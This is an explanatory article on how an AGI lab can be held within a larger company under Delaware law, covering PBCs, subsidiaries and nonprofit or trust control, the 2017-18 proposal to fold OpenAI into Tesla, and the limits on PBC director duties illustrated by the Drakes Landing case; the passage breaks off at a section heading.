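# Holding an AGI lab inside a larger company: benefit corporations, subsidiaries and nonprofit control

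## How parents, subsidiaries, benefit corporations and nonprofits work

An AGI lab is an organisation that tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some labs also have a public mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and OpenAI's *Our structure* gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Whether such a mission lasts depends partly on the lab's legal structure, which determines who can redirect the work once it becomes valuable. A lab can be an independent company, a company owned by another company, a department with no separate legal existence, or a business controlled by a charity.

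The computing power behind large AI systems costs more than donors give, so a lab that wants to keep up has to find investors or join a richer company. Investors expect returns, and founders who take their money worry that the pursuit of profit will crowd out the mission. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to scale up its work. It reorganised again in October 2025 and defended the change as a way to raise the capital its mission required. A write-up of an event OpenAI held that week linked the need for capital to computing power. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the reorganisation also ended the caps on investors' profits, and critics asked whether the nonprofit had got a bad deal.

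### What a company is, and who decides what

A company is legally a person, separate from the people behind it. Founders create one by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with a state government. Once the charter is filed, the company is what the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter calls a "body corporate", with its own property and debts. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors ordinarily cannot pursue them for more unless the charter provides otherwise or the shareholders' own conduct makes them liable.

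Each American state has its own company law. Delaware's is especially influential because the state is a leading place of incorporation, as the practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) explains.

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's board of directors, not its shareholders, manages the business or directs the people who do. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's, but according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, business decisions generally belong to the board. At an AI lab, those decisions would include what to build and when to release it. A shareholder who dislikes a product launch cannot overrule it and can only help to replace the directors who allowed it.

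A shareholder with a majority of the votes can normally choose the whole board. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, shareholders normally elect directors each year, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win. If one shareholder holds 60 of a company's 100 shares, that shareholder's candidates win all five board seats, and the holders of the other 40 shares elect no one.

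A charter can soften this by adopting cumulative voting, which gives shareholders one vote per share for each seat and lets them concentrate those votes on a few candidates. The minority in the example would then have 200 votes and could guarantee itself two seats by giving 100 votes to each of two candidates, since the majority's 300 votes cannot give more than three candidates 100 each. The majority would still control the board with the other three of the five seats.

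Shareholders with a majority of the votes can generally remove a director without waiting for the next election or giving a reason. The main exception is a board whose members serve staggered terms, where shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. A sole shareholder can fill the board by signing a written consent, without holding a meeting.

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty. *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020) explains that under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court does not second-guess a decision that has any rational business purpose. The rule protects directors who have no personal stake in the outcome and have informed themselves before deciding. It gives a sympathetic board some room to spend money on safety or public benefit, but it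 does not require a board to do so.

### What a charter does

A company's charter takes precedence over its other internal rules. It must specify the company's purpose and classes of shares, and founders who care about a mission have reason to examine both carefully.

A company's purpose clause usually restricts it very little. Delaware law accepts a clause permitting "any lawful act or activity", and a company with that clause may build AGI, sell cars or do both. Founders who want their mission to have legal force must write a more specific clause.

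A company's share classes determine who holds power. *Stock and Dividends*, in the Delaware Code, provides that shares may carry full, limited or no voting rights, so a company can separate control from the right to profits. A special-class share carries a defined power, such as electing directors or vetoing charter changes, but has little or no economic value. Its holder might choose most of the board while being entitled to almost none of the profits.

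None of this is permanent, because a corporation can amend its charter. The textbook chapter on Open Casebook explains that the board must propose an amendment and a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter expressly allows an amendment to change the company's purpose.

Founders can make the charter harder to amend. If it requires a larger vote, such as two-thirds, for a given change, only the same larger vote can remove that requirement. When an amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class votes on it separately and can block it. Without such protections, requiring consent from both the board and the shareholders offers little protection in a company with one dominant shareholder, because the shareholder who approves the amendment also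 chose the board that proposed it.

### Parents, subsidiaries and divisions

A parent is a company that owns enough of another company's shares to control it, and the company it controls is a subsidiary. Control usually comes from owning more than half of the voting shares, according to the Black's Law Dictionary definition in *Partial Ownership of Subsidiaries, Unity of Purpose, and Antitrust Liability*. But in its rules on conflicts of interest, the Delaware Code treats a person with only a third of the votes as a controlling shareholder if that person also has managerial authority over the business and the two together give them power equivalent to a majority stake. A subsidiary is wholly owned if the parent owns all its shares, but it is still a separate legal company with its own charter, board and debts.

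A parent can also run the project as an internal division instead of a separate company. A division may have a name, a head and a thousand staff, but it has no charter, no directors in the legal sense and no shares. Its contracts are the parent's contracts. Any mission statement it has is a policy of the parent, and the parent's management can rewrite it.

Putting a business in a separate company sometimes makes hardly any difference. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Copperweld Corp. et al. v. Independence Tube Corp* (1984) involved Regal Tube, a Chicago maker of steel tubing. Regal was a wholly owned subsidiary until 1968, when a new owner, Lear Siegler, turned it into an unincorporated division. In 1972 Copperweld bought the division and moved its assets into a new wholly owned subsidiary. A competitor later accused Copperweld and Regal of conspiring against it, under an antitrust law that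 applies only when two separate parties act together.

The Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other in that sense, because they have "a complete unity of interest". It saw no meaningful difference between Regal's operations as a division and as a subsidiary. Three justices dissented, and the majority limited its ruling to one antitrust provision and to wholly owned subsidiaries, so the ruling doesn't cover what directors owe to a mission. It still gives founders reason not to assume that putting a lab in its own company will by itself give the lab its own aims.

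Parents also form subsidiaries to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about the cost of cleaning up pollution, the Supreme Court began with the "deeply ingrained" principle that a parent is not liable for its subsidiaries' acts, as Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* recounts. But a court may "pierce the veil", or disregard the separation between the companies. A parent can also be liable for its own acts. The Department of Justice's *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998) stressed that a parent may have to answer for pollution if it becomes involved in operating the subsidiary's facility. *Bestfoods* was decided under a pollution statute, and a court would have to work out how the same idea applies to harm from an AI system. Still, the general principle gives a parent some reason to keep a risky project in a subsidiary and limit its own involvement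 in running it.

A subsidiary can also sell a minority of its shares to outside investors or give its staff shares in the lab alone, and its charter can name a purpose that differs from the parent's. A division can do none of this, but it is convenient because the parent can move people, money and computers in and out without any dealings between two companies.

### Two meanings of "B Corp"

People use "B Corp" for both a legal form and a private certification, and Cooley GO's *B Corp* warns that the two are easy to confuse.

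Delaware's version of the benefit corporation is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people the company materially affects. An existing company becomes a PBC by amending its charter. In New York and California, "public benefit corporation" can also refer to other entities, including nonprofits.

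A Certified B Corporation, by contrast, is a company that has passed an assessment by B Lab, a nonprofit founded in 2006. B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) compares the certificate to an organic label on milk. In 2023 a company needed at least 80 points on B Lab's questionnaire about its treatment of workers, suppliers, communities and the environment, and it had to recertify every three years. A PBC needs no minimum score. It reports on its own performance, and no outside body assesses it unless it arranges this.

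Much of the confusion between the B Corp certificate and the benefit corporation arises because B Lab, which issues the certificate, also campaigned for the legal form. Maryland enacted the form first, in 2010, and Delaware followed in 2013. B Lab requires a corporation that seeks the certificate to adopt the legal form first, wherever the state offers it. A cooperative or a limited liability company can make the commitment in other ways, so B Lab's *What's the difference between a Certified B Corp and a benefit corporation?* describes the legal form as only one way to meet the certificate's legal requirement. A PBC does not have to apply to B Lab.

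Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo say that directors of ordinary Delaware companies had some leeway for social responsibility under the business judgment rule, but ultimately had to act to maximise the value of the enterprise. The PBC form turned that leeway into a duty to balance social responsibility with shareholder value. B Lab slightly overstates the contrast when it justifies the form by saying that traditional company law gives directors a single duty, to maximise value for shareholders.

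When OpenAI's founders were choosing a structure for the lab, they used "B Corp" to mean the legal form, a benefit corporation, rather than a company certified by B Lab. One example is a 2018 text message about making OpenAI a "B Corp subsidiary" of Tesla.

### Nonprofits, trusts and the five arrangements

A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay. In Delaware it can be a nonstock corporation, which has members instead, so an investor can't take it over by buying up shares. Its governing body can amend the charter by majority vote, unless the charter also requires the members' approval. A nonprofit therefore depends heavily on who sits on its board.

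A charity may own shares in a business. Under nonprofit control, a charity bound by its own purpose chooses the directors of a business. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes such an arrangement, in which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC and both have the same mission. The charity and the business must remain separate organisations because Delaware does not allow a nonprofit nonstock corporation to merge with a PBC.

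A trust can do a similar job without owning much of the company. Its trustees hold property for a stated purpose or for other people's benefit, and that property can be a special class of share that elects directors. Anthropic, another AGI lab, has such a trust. Under Delaware law, if a company's charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause, however many ordinary shares the investors hold.

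These pieces combine into five arrangements for an AGI lab.

| Arrangement | Owner | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Internal division | The parent, which employs the staff and holds the assets directly | The parent's own purpose |
| Ordinary subsidiary | The parent, through all or most of the shares | Any lawful business; if wholly owned, the interests of the parent and its shareholders |
| PBC subsidiary | The parent, through all or most of the shares | A balance of shareholders' money, the people affected and a named public benefit |
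| PBC controlled by a nonprofit | The nonprofit, usually alongside investors and employees | The same balance in the business; a charitable purpose in the nonprofit above it |
| PBC with a trust electing directors | Investors and employees; the trust's share has little or no economic value | The same balance in the business; the trust's own purpose guides its choice of directors |

### Four questions for any structure

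The names of these arrangements don't fully describe how they work. Two companies can both be PBCs and have the same sentence about humanity in their charters, but differ completely in who can abandon it. Four questions help distinguish the arrangements.

1. Who picks the directors? The board controls the work from day to day, so this matters more than who receives the profits. The answer may be a parent, a crowd of investors, a charity or a trust.

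2. Whom must the directors serve? In a wholly owned ordinary subsidiary, the directors' only obligation is to manage it in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders, according to Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo. In a PBC, directors must also take account of the public benefit and the people affected.

3. Who can sue? A duty is worth little if nobody can take a breach of it to court. The right to bring a particular claim is called standing. Shareholders often use a derivative suit, in which a shareholder brings a claim that belongs to the company itself, typically against its own directors. Members of the public whom the mission should protect may have no standing at all.

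4. Who can change the purpose? In an ordinary Delaware company the board and a majority of the shares can do it together. A special-class share or a higher voting threshold can give somebody else a veto, and then one has to ask who holds the veto and what might persuade them to give it up.

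## The 2018 proposal to make OpenAI a subsidiary of Tesla

In late 2017 and early 2018, Elon Musk tried to move OpenAI into Tesla, the electric car company he runs. He had founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and he was co-chair of its board and its biggest donor. The other three refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

Most of the evidence about the proposal comes from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Each side published the messages that suited its case, and witnesses had to recall events from more than eight years earlier. Emails and notes from the time are better evidence, although they leave out a lot.

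### The cost of AGI

OpenAI's researchers learned how expensive AGI might be while training a program to play the video game Dota 2. In a June 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever told Musk that a large cluster of computers used to let a lab run many experiments at once. This was only a modest advantage, so a university lab could compete with Google. By 2017 researchers could join hundreds of chips to run a single experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle, so a lab needed 10 to 100 times more hardware than before to keep up.

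A month later Sutskever asked to expand from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors, the chips that labs use to train AI systems. He estimated that the hardware would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough for AGI.

OpenAI would eventually need billions of dollars, but its immediate needs were much smaller. In November 2017 Brockman put them at no more than $150 million for 2018 and said that more money would not speed up the work at that point, according to notes that appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The founders therefore had some time to look for the billions elsewhere. Musk thought they would fail, and according to the notes he predicted that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills".

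The founders also depended on Musk's donations. Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Musk pledged $1 billion but gave $38 million before he left. In August 2017, while the founders were negotiating over a new structure, Musk told his staff to keep withholding his usual quarterly gift of $5 million, according to a trial exhibit summarised in Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

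### The company Musk set up in September 2017

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right at first but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. According to notes that OpenAI published from a September call, Sutskever did not much like pairing the nonprofit with an ordinary for-profit company, because the company would not be "beholden" to the mission. He preferred a new company that would be. Musk agreed, though he wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". He promised to look into the "B-corp", which he said he had never heard of until Altman mentioned it.

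Musk then had Jared Birchall, who managed his personal wealth, register a Delaware PBC called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. on 15 September 2017. The founders never moved OpenAI into it, because they could not agree on who would control it.

OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever seem to have been willing to accept that. Field describes a table of shareholdings that Birchall sent to Musk in September and attributed to Brockman and Sutskever. It gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders 11.01% each, with further shares for employees.

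The board was harder to agree on. Musk wanted the first investors, mainly himself, to appoint four directors and ordinary shareholders to elect three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would "change quickly". His share of the votes would fall to a quarter as the board grew to 16 members.

Musk also proposed that a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could then have blocked a new one, so Musk's four appointees could have preserved his majority indefinitely. His promise to give up control would have depended on his goodwill.

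On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They doubted he would give up control once the company was making real progress. Musk replied within minutes that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay.

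### The choice in November 2017

OpenAI says that Musk then asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats, promise not to leave for a period and sign an agreement not to recruit its staff. They never accepted. A few weeks later, by OpenAI's account, he was arguing that only a merger with Tesla could pay for AGI, and he seemed ready to start a rival lab there whatever they decided.

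Brockman took notes on 6 November as he, Altman and Sutskever discussed what to do. Altman did not mind if Musk did AI work inside Tesla, unless it became "weirdly competitive". He could imagine a workable way for OpenAI to depend on Tesla. Sutskever did not want Tesla to be OpenAI's only strategy. He had a mild preference for a "b-corp", or PBC, but said he could be happy in a nonprofit.

After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp" and that they preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. His final list of options, which did not include joining Tesla, put a public benefit corporation with a suitable control structure first, a nonprofit with plenty of funding second, and quitting to start something of their own third.

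### Musk's case for Tesla

OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed to another plan, in which the lab would try to raise $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. He had changed his mind by the end of the month.

On 31 January Musk wrote to the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and suggested that both might happen at once. In its published timeline, OpenAI summarised this as a claim that the lab would fail unless it merged into Tesla, which goes further than what Musk wrote.

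Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI in June 2017, made the detailed argument for joining Tesla after Musk forwarded him the exchange. According to Field, Karpathy replied that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale it needed to compete with Google. If it kept publishing its research anyway, it might only be helping Google for free. He considered a "for-profit pivot" but worried that building a product from scratch would distract the researchers and that investors might push them in the wrong direction. He thought OpenAI's most promising option was to attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow".

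Karpathy compared the plan to a rocket. Tesla had already built the first stage, the supply chain and onboard computer for its Model 3 car. OpenAI's researchers would help with the second stage, a full self-driving system, which he expected in about two or three years. Tesla could then sell many more cars and use the revenue to fund AI research at the necessary scale. Musk sent this to Brockman and Sutskever and told them Karpathy was right. He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could hope to compete with Google, though he thought even Tesla's chances were small.

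In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) summarized this exchange as a proposal by Musk for a "for-profit pivot" with Tesla as the "cash cow." Both phrases were Karpathy's, and he had used "for-profit pivot" for an option he liked less than the Tesla one. Musk did endorse Karpathy's conclusion, so the filing is right on that point.

Under Karpathy's plan, OpenAI's researchers would have begun by working on cars. OpenAI says that Musk had already asked for help with Autopilot, Tesla's self-driving program, in early 2017, and that Brockman, Sutskever and Karpathy all spent significant time on it.

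### What the subsidiary might have looked like

The idea of a benefit corporation inside Tesla appears in an email from Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and carried messages between him and the other founders. She later sat on OpenAI's board and had four children with Musk.

The email listed possible solutions for Musk, three of which involved developing AGI at Tesla, as Lopatto reported in *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (2026). One suggestion was to make OpenAI a PBC subsidiary of Tesla, and another was to recruit Altman as an "anchor" for Tesla's AI work. She also proposed finding a way to hire Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind.

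The email is good evidence that Zilis put the idea to Musk, but weaker evidence that he wanted the subsidiary to be a PBC, because she told him she had brainstormed the list to save him time. Business Standard's *Elon Musk weighed offering Sam Altman a Tesla board seat, jury told* reports that he did want some kind of subsidiary. Techzine, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Zilis testified that Musk proposed one and the other three founders refused. She was vaguer about the timing, answering that it "would have been an idea on the table then" when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk was still urging his co-founders to join Tesla in early 2018.

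It is also unclear whether Musk offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board or only discussed it. Lopatto writes that he offered one in November 2017. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Zilis whether Musk had "offered or discussed offering" a seat, and Zilis said she recalled that. Musk was also considering a new AI lab at Tesla in the same period. Zilis wrote an email about an event to announce it, but she testified that the lab "never got legs".

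No term sheet for the subsidiary has surfaced. The emails about the September PBC give proposed shareholdings and board seats, but no comparable details are available for the Tesla proposal. It is therefore unknown who would have chosen the subsidiary's directors, what purpose its charter would have named, or whether anyone besides Tesla would have held shares.

OpenAI says the lab would have had a budget of a billion dollars right away and much more later, but it does not say what would have obliged Tesla to keep paying. OpenAI was a nonprofit, so it had no shares for Tesla to buy. The founders would presumably have had to move its staff and research into a new company, and nobody has explained what the nonprofit would have received in return.

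### Why the co-founders refused

OpenAI said in its court filing that it rejected the proposal mainly because putting AGI under a company controlled by Musk was inconsistent with its mission. The same objection had ended the September negotiations. Making the subsidiary a public benefit corporation would not have resolved it, because Tesla, as the parent, could normally still have chosen the directors.

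Brockman and Sutskever had also raised a concern about Tesla that did not depend on who ran it. In their email of 20 September, they discussed buying Cerebras, an AI chip maker, and expected Musk would want Tesla to make the purchase. They wrote that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' return, "which is not aligned with OpenAI's mission". They called this one of their smaller concerns, and it was about buying a chip company rather than about OpenAI, but the same reasoning applies more strongly to a lab that Tesla owns. A PBC charter might have helped, since it would have required the subsidiary's directors to consider more than Tesla's profits.

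OpenAI also says its team did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI instead. He told Musk on 31 January that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit and that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". His private notes from November show that remaining a nonprofit was his second choice. He and Sutskever had wanted a public benefit corporation, provided they could agree on who controlled it.

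### How each side reads the proposal

William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told reporters during the trial that Musk had tried to "co-opt" OpenAI and absorb it into Tesla. He said the board seat was meant to induce Altman to abandon the mission, and that Musk left when it did not work.

In Musk's account, the others abandoned a charity. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he said. He testified that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

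Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's November notes. Brockman had written that the founders could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that when a judge quoted the first remark in a pretrial ruling, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had knowingly given Musk false assurances. OpenAI replies that Brockman was explaining why it would be dishonest to accept Musk's terms, and that he never accepted them.

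Neither version fits all the documents. Musk's objection to converting a nonprofit is hard to reconcile with his own proposals to put the lab first in a for-profit company under his initial control and then inside Tesla. He said in September 2017 that the nonprofit should continue in some form, but it is unclear whether he still intended that when he proposed Tesla. The other founders also wanted a for-profit company. Zilis testified that the four considered many structures and never all agreed on one, according to Local News Matters (2026). She also conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The founders disagreed most persistently over who would be in charge.

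### What Tesla would have had to justify to its shareholders

Tesla's shares trade on a stock exchange, which gave Musk less freedom there than at SpaceX, his private rocket company. While planning OpenAI in 2015, he suggested that its staff could take some of their pay in SpaceX shares. He wrote that he could "pretty much do what I want on the SpaceX side" because it was private.

Tesla's board would have had to explain to outside investors why a car company should spend a billion dollars, and soon far more, on a research lab with no product. Karpathy's plan offered the commercial reason that OpenAI would help Tesla sell self-driving cars. Musk sometimes gave a less commercial reason. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the video game company Valve, that he had turned to Tesla because its cash flow could pay for hardware with some chance to "keep Google honest". Tesla's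 shareholders might have questioned how much that would benefit the company.

Musk's two roles would have made the explanation harder. At the trial, Savitt questioned him about his competing loyalties as an OpenAI director and the head of Tesla, focusing on what he owed to OpenAI. Tesla's shareholders could also have asked whether their company was funding the lab for Tesla's benefit or to support a project that its chief executive had started elsewhere.

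Under a binding public mission, Tesla might also have had to pay for AGI without being free to keep all the profits from it. Tesla could most easily have defended the purchase by having OpenAI's researchers work on its cars, but that would have taken them away from the work OpenAI was founded to do.

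## What directors of a public benefit corporation must do, and who can make them

In 2017 Sutskever hoped that a PBC would be beholden to OpenAI's mission in a way that an ordinary company would not. Delaware's PBC statute does require directors to consider the company's mission, but it lets them decide how much weight to give it. The statute also protects them from most lawsuits over that decision, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue.

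### The benefit in the charter

A Delaware PBC must identify itself as one in the heading of its charter, and its purpose clause must name at least one specific public benefit. The Delaware Code defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The effect can be of many kinds, such as medical, educational, scientific or technological, so almost any mission an AI lab might choose would qualify.

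Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise founders to choose a benefit narrower than the statute's general language, but broad enough that they won't have to keep amending the charter. For example, a company that feeds schoolchildren should name nutritious meals as its benefit and leave out its current method of supplying them. This is harder for an AGI lab, because a clause about particular safety tests would soon be out of date, while one about benefiting humanity gives a court very little to measure.

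### The balancing requirement

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected by the corporation's conduct, and the stated public benefit. It does not rank or weight these interests, so the stated benefit does not take priority over the other two.

Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo suggest treating the requirement as a set of goals: a competitive return for shareholders, a net positive effect on society and the environment, and progress on the benefit named in the charter. They think the second goal may be too broad to hold directors to account. It is much easier to tell whether directors are working on the charter's benefit, so the charter's wording matters.

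Suppose a lab's charter names the safe development of AGI as its public benefit. Releasing a new model now would earn the lab $1 billion over the next three months, but the safety staff want those months for further tests. The directors have to consider the money, the people a faulty model could harm, and the safe development of AGI. The statute does not specify how much weight to give each.

### What protects directors from lawsuits

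Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A member of the public therefore can't sue a lab's directors for failing to benefit humanity, even if the lab's charter promises to do so. Someone injured by the lab's product might still have a claim against the company for the injury under other law.

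The same section contains a safe harbour for balancing decisions. It treats directors as having met their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe this as a business judgment rule written into the statute.

Under section 365(c), owning shares in the company does not by itself stop a director from counting as disinterested in a balancing decision, unless it would create a conflict of interest in an ordinary company. A director with a fortune in the lab's shares could therefore vote for the early release and normally keep the safe harbour's protection.

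Section 365(c) also limits the damages directors might have to pay. Any Delaware company's charter can spare its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. For this purpose, Section 365(c) treats a failure to balance as neither disloyal nor in bad faith if there was no conflict of interest. A shareholder who proved such a failure would therefore normally have to ask for an injunction, a court order telling the directors to do something or stop doing it.

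Founders can change the limit in section 365(c), which applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A lab's charter could treat a failure to balance as a breach of loyalty and so expose directors to damages, though this might make it harder to recruit directors.

### Reports to shareholders

Under section 366, a PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so the company is largely judged by criteria its own board has set.

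Delaware law does not require the company to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws do. Other states are often stricter. By 2015, most had largely followed a model law that requires a report every year, an assessment against a third party's standard, and publication on the company's website (Murray 2015, *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*). B Lab, which drafted the model law, considered Delaware's version too flexible.

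### Who can sue

Under Section 367, shareholders can sue over the balancing requirement only if, alone or together, they own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

The two rules give very different results for a large company. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, reported valuations in June 2026 of $840 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, both PBCs. The table shows the stake plaintiffs would need in companies of various sizes, assuming all shares are worth the same.

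| Value of the company | Stake needed if unlisted | Stake needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million |
| $850 billion | $17 billion | $2 million |

In the unlisted $850 billion company, it would take twenty investors with $850 million each to bring a case. If the company listed its shares, a single investor holding about one in every 425,000 shares could do it. Listing a lab would greatly increase the number of people who could enforce its mission in court, but it would also expose the lab to investors who care mainly about the share price.

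The threshold applies only to claims about balancing, so a smaller shareholder can still sue over self-dealing, for example. Derivative plaintiffs must also meet the usual conditions for such suits, which normally include having owned shares when the directors made the decision. So a campaigner who bought $2 million of shares after reading about a reckless product launch could not bring a derivative suit over it.

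Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo explain that plaintiffs would have to allege that the directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, had pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it, or had made a trade-off that no rational person would make. Showing that the directors gave the mission less weight than the plaintiffs would have liked would not be enough.

### Selling a company: the *Revlon* rule

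Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have the least freedom when they sell control of it. Under *Revlon*, a 1986 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court, they must seek the best price reasonably available for the shareholders. Suppose two companies bid for an AI lab, and the higher bidder has a poor safety record. The lab's directors could not accept the lower bid just because they thought the lower bidder would handle the technology more responsibly.

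In *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"* (2014), Leo Strine, then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, considered releasing directors from *Revlon* one of the most important consequences of the PBC statute. Frederick Alexander and colleagues were less sure. They suggested the same year that a court might defer to directors on how to divide the value of a sale between shareholders and the public, but still examine whether they had acted reasonably to get as much total value as possible. No Delaware court ruled on the question until July 2026.

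### *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*

*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026) concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. Cook decided the case for the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes. The defendants had asked him to dismiss it before trial, so he took the facts from the plaintiffs' complaint.

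MPower ran short of cash at the start of 2025. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by 31 January, and its attempts to sell new shares had failed. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its shares. They offered $15 million on 20 January, then raised the offer to $20 million on 30 January and added a right to convert their debt into shares.

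The conversion price was $2.04 a share and later rose to $2.25. MPower's previous financing round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. If the funds converted their debt, they would own nearly 85% of the company, and the other shareholders' stake would fall from 74.5% to about 15%.

The board approved the terms but kept the right to look for a better offer. It then gave the decision to a committee of three directors who had no personal interest in the deal. MPower's lawyer and chief executive recommended a shareholder vote, while a director Tilden Park had chosen argued against one. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and gave outsiders nine days to study the company's records and make offers. A group of existing shareholders offered to raise $20 million, but Gordian turned the offer down.

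In mid-March, holders of more than half of the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without holding one. The funds agreed to lend about $28 million and gained the right to appoint seven directors and to block new shares, mergers and changes to the company's governing documents.

Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee for breach of duty and sued the funds for helping it. They complained mainly about the dilution of their shares and said Gordian should have searched harder for a better deal.

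#### No duty to get the best price

Cook distinguished a standard of conduct, which is what directors must do, from a standard of review, which is how closely a court checks whether they did it. Earlier Delaware decisions had been unclear about which one *Revlon* created. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to get the best price, because that would conflict with their statutory duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests.

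Cook did not decide how closely a court should examine the sale of a PBC, because he found that the safe harbour protected the committee anyway. When an ordinary company sells control, Delaware courts use enhanced scrutiny, which is stricter than the business judgment rule and tests whether the directors had a reasonable aim and took reasonable steps towards it. Cook thought a modified version might apply to PBCs, since a change of control has the same "enormous implications" for them. A court might then examine whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness.

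#### The dismissal under the safe harbour

The plaintiffs had to plead facts suggesting that the committee did not meet the safe harbour's conditions. They conceded that the committee members were disinterested and acknowledged having no facts to show gross negligence, the level of carelessness that matters under the business judgment rule.

The plaintiffs might still have argued, under enhanced scrutiny, that the committee had not taken reasonable steps to inform itself. But PBC directors must consider three interests, and the complaint covered only the shareholders' financial interest. The plaintiffs later argued in a brief that the committee had not balanced the interests at all. Cook rejected this because they had not put it in their complaint and offered no facts to support it. He noted that they had not used their right as shareholders to request MPower's records.

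The plaintiffs also failed to show that no sensible person would have approved the deal. Cook treated this condition as a test for waste, which occurs only when a company gets essentially nothing in return for what it gives, but MPower had received money it urgently needed.

The judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. The claim against the funds also failed, because directors who meet the safe harbour's conditions have by definition satisfied their duties, so there was no breach for the funds to have assisted. According to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, some of Delaware's other safe harbours protect only the directors and may leave the other party to a deal exposed.

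#### How much the ruling settles

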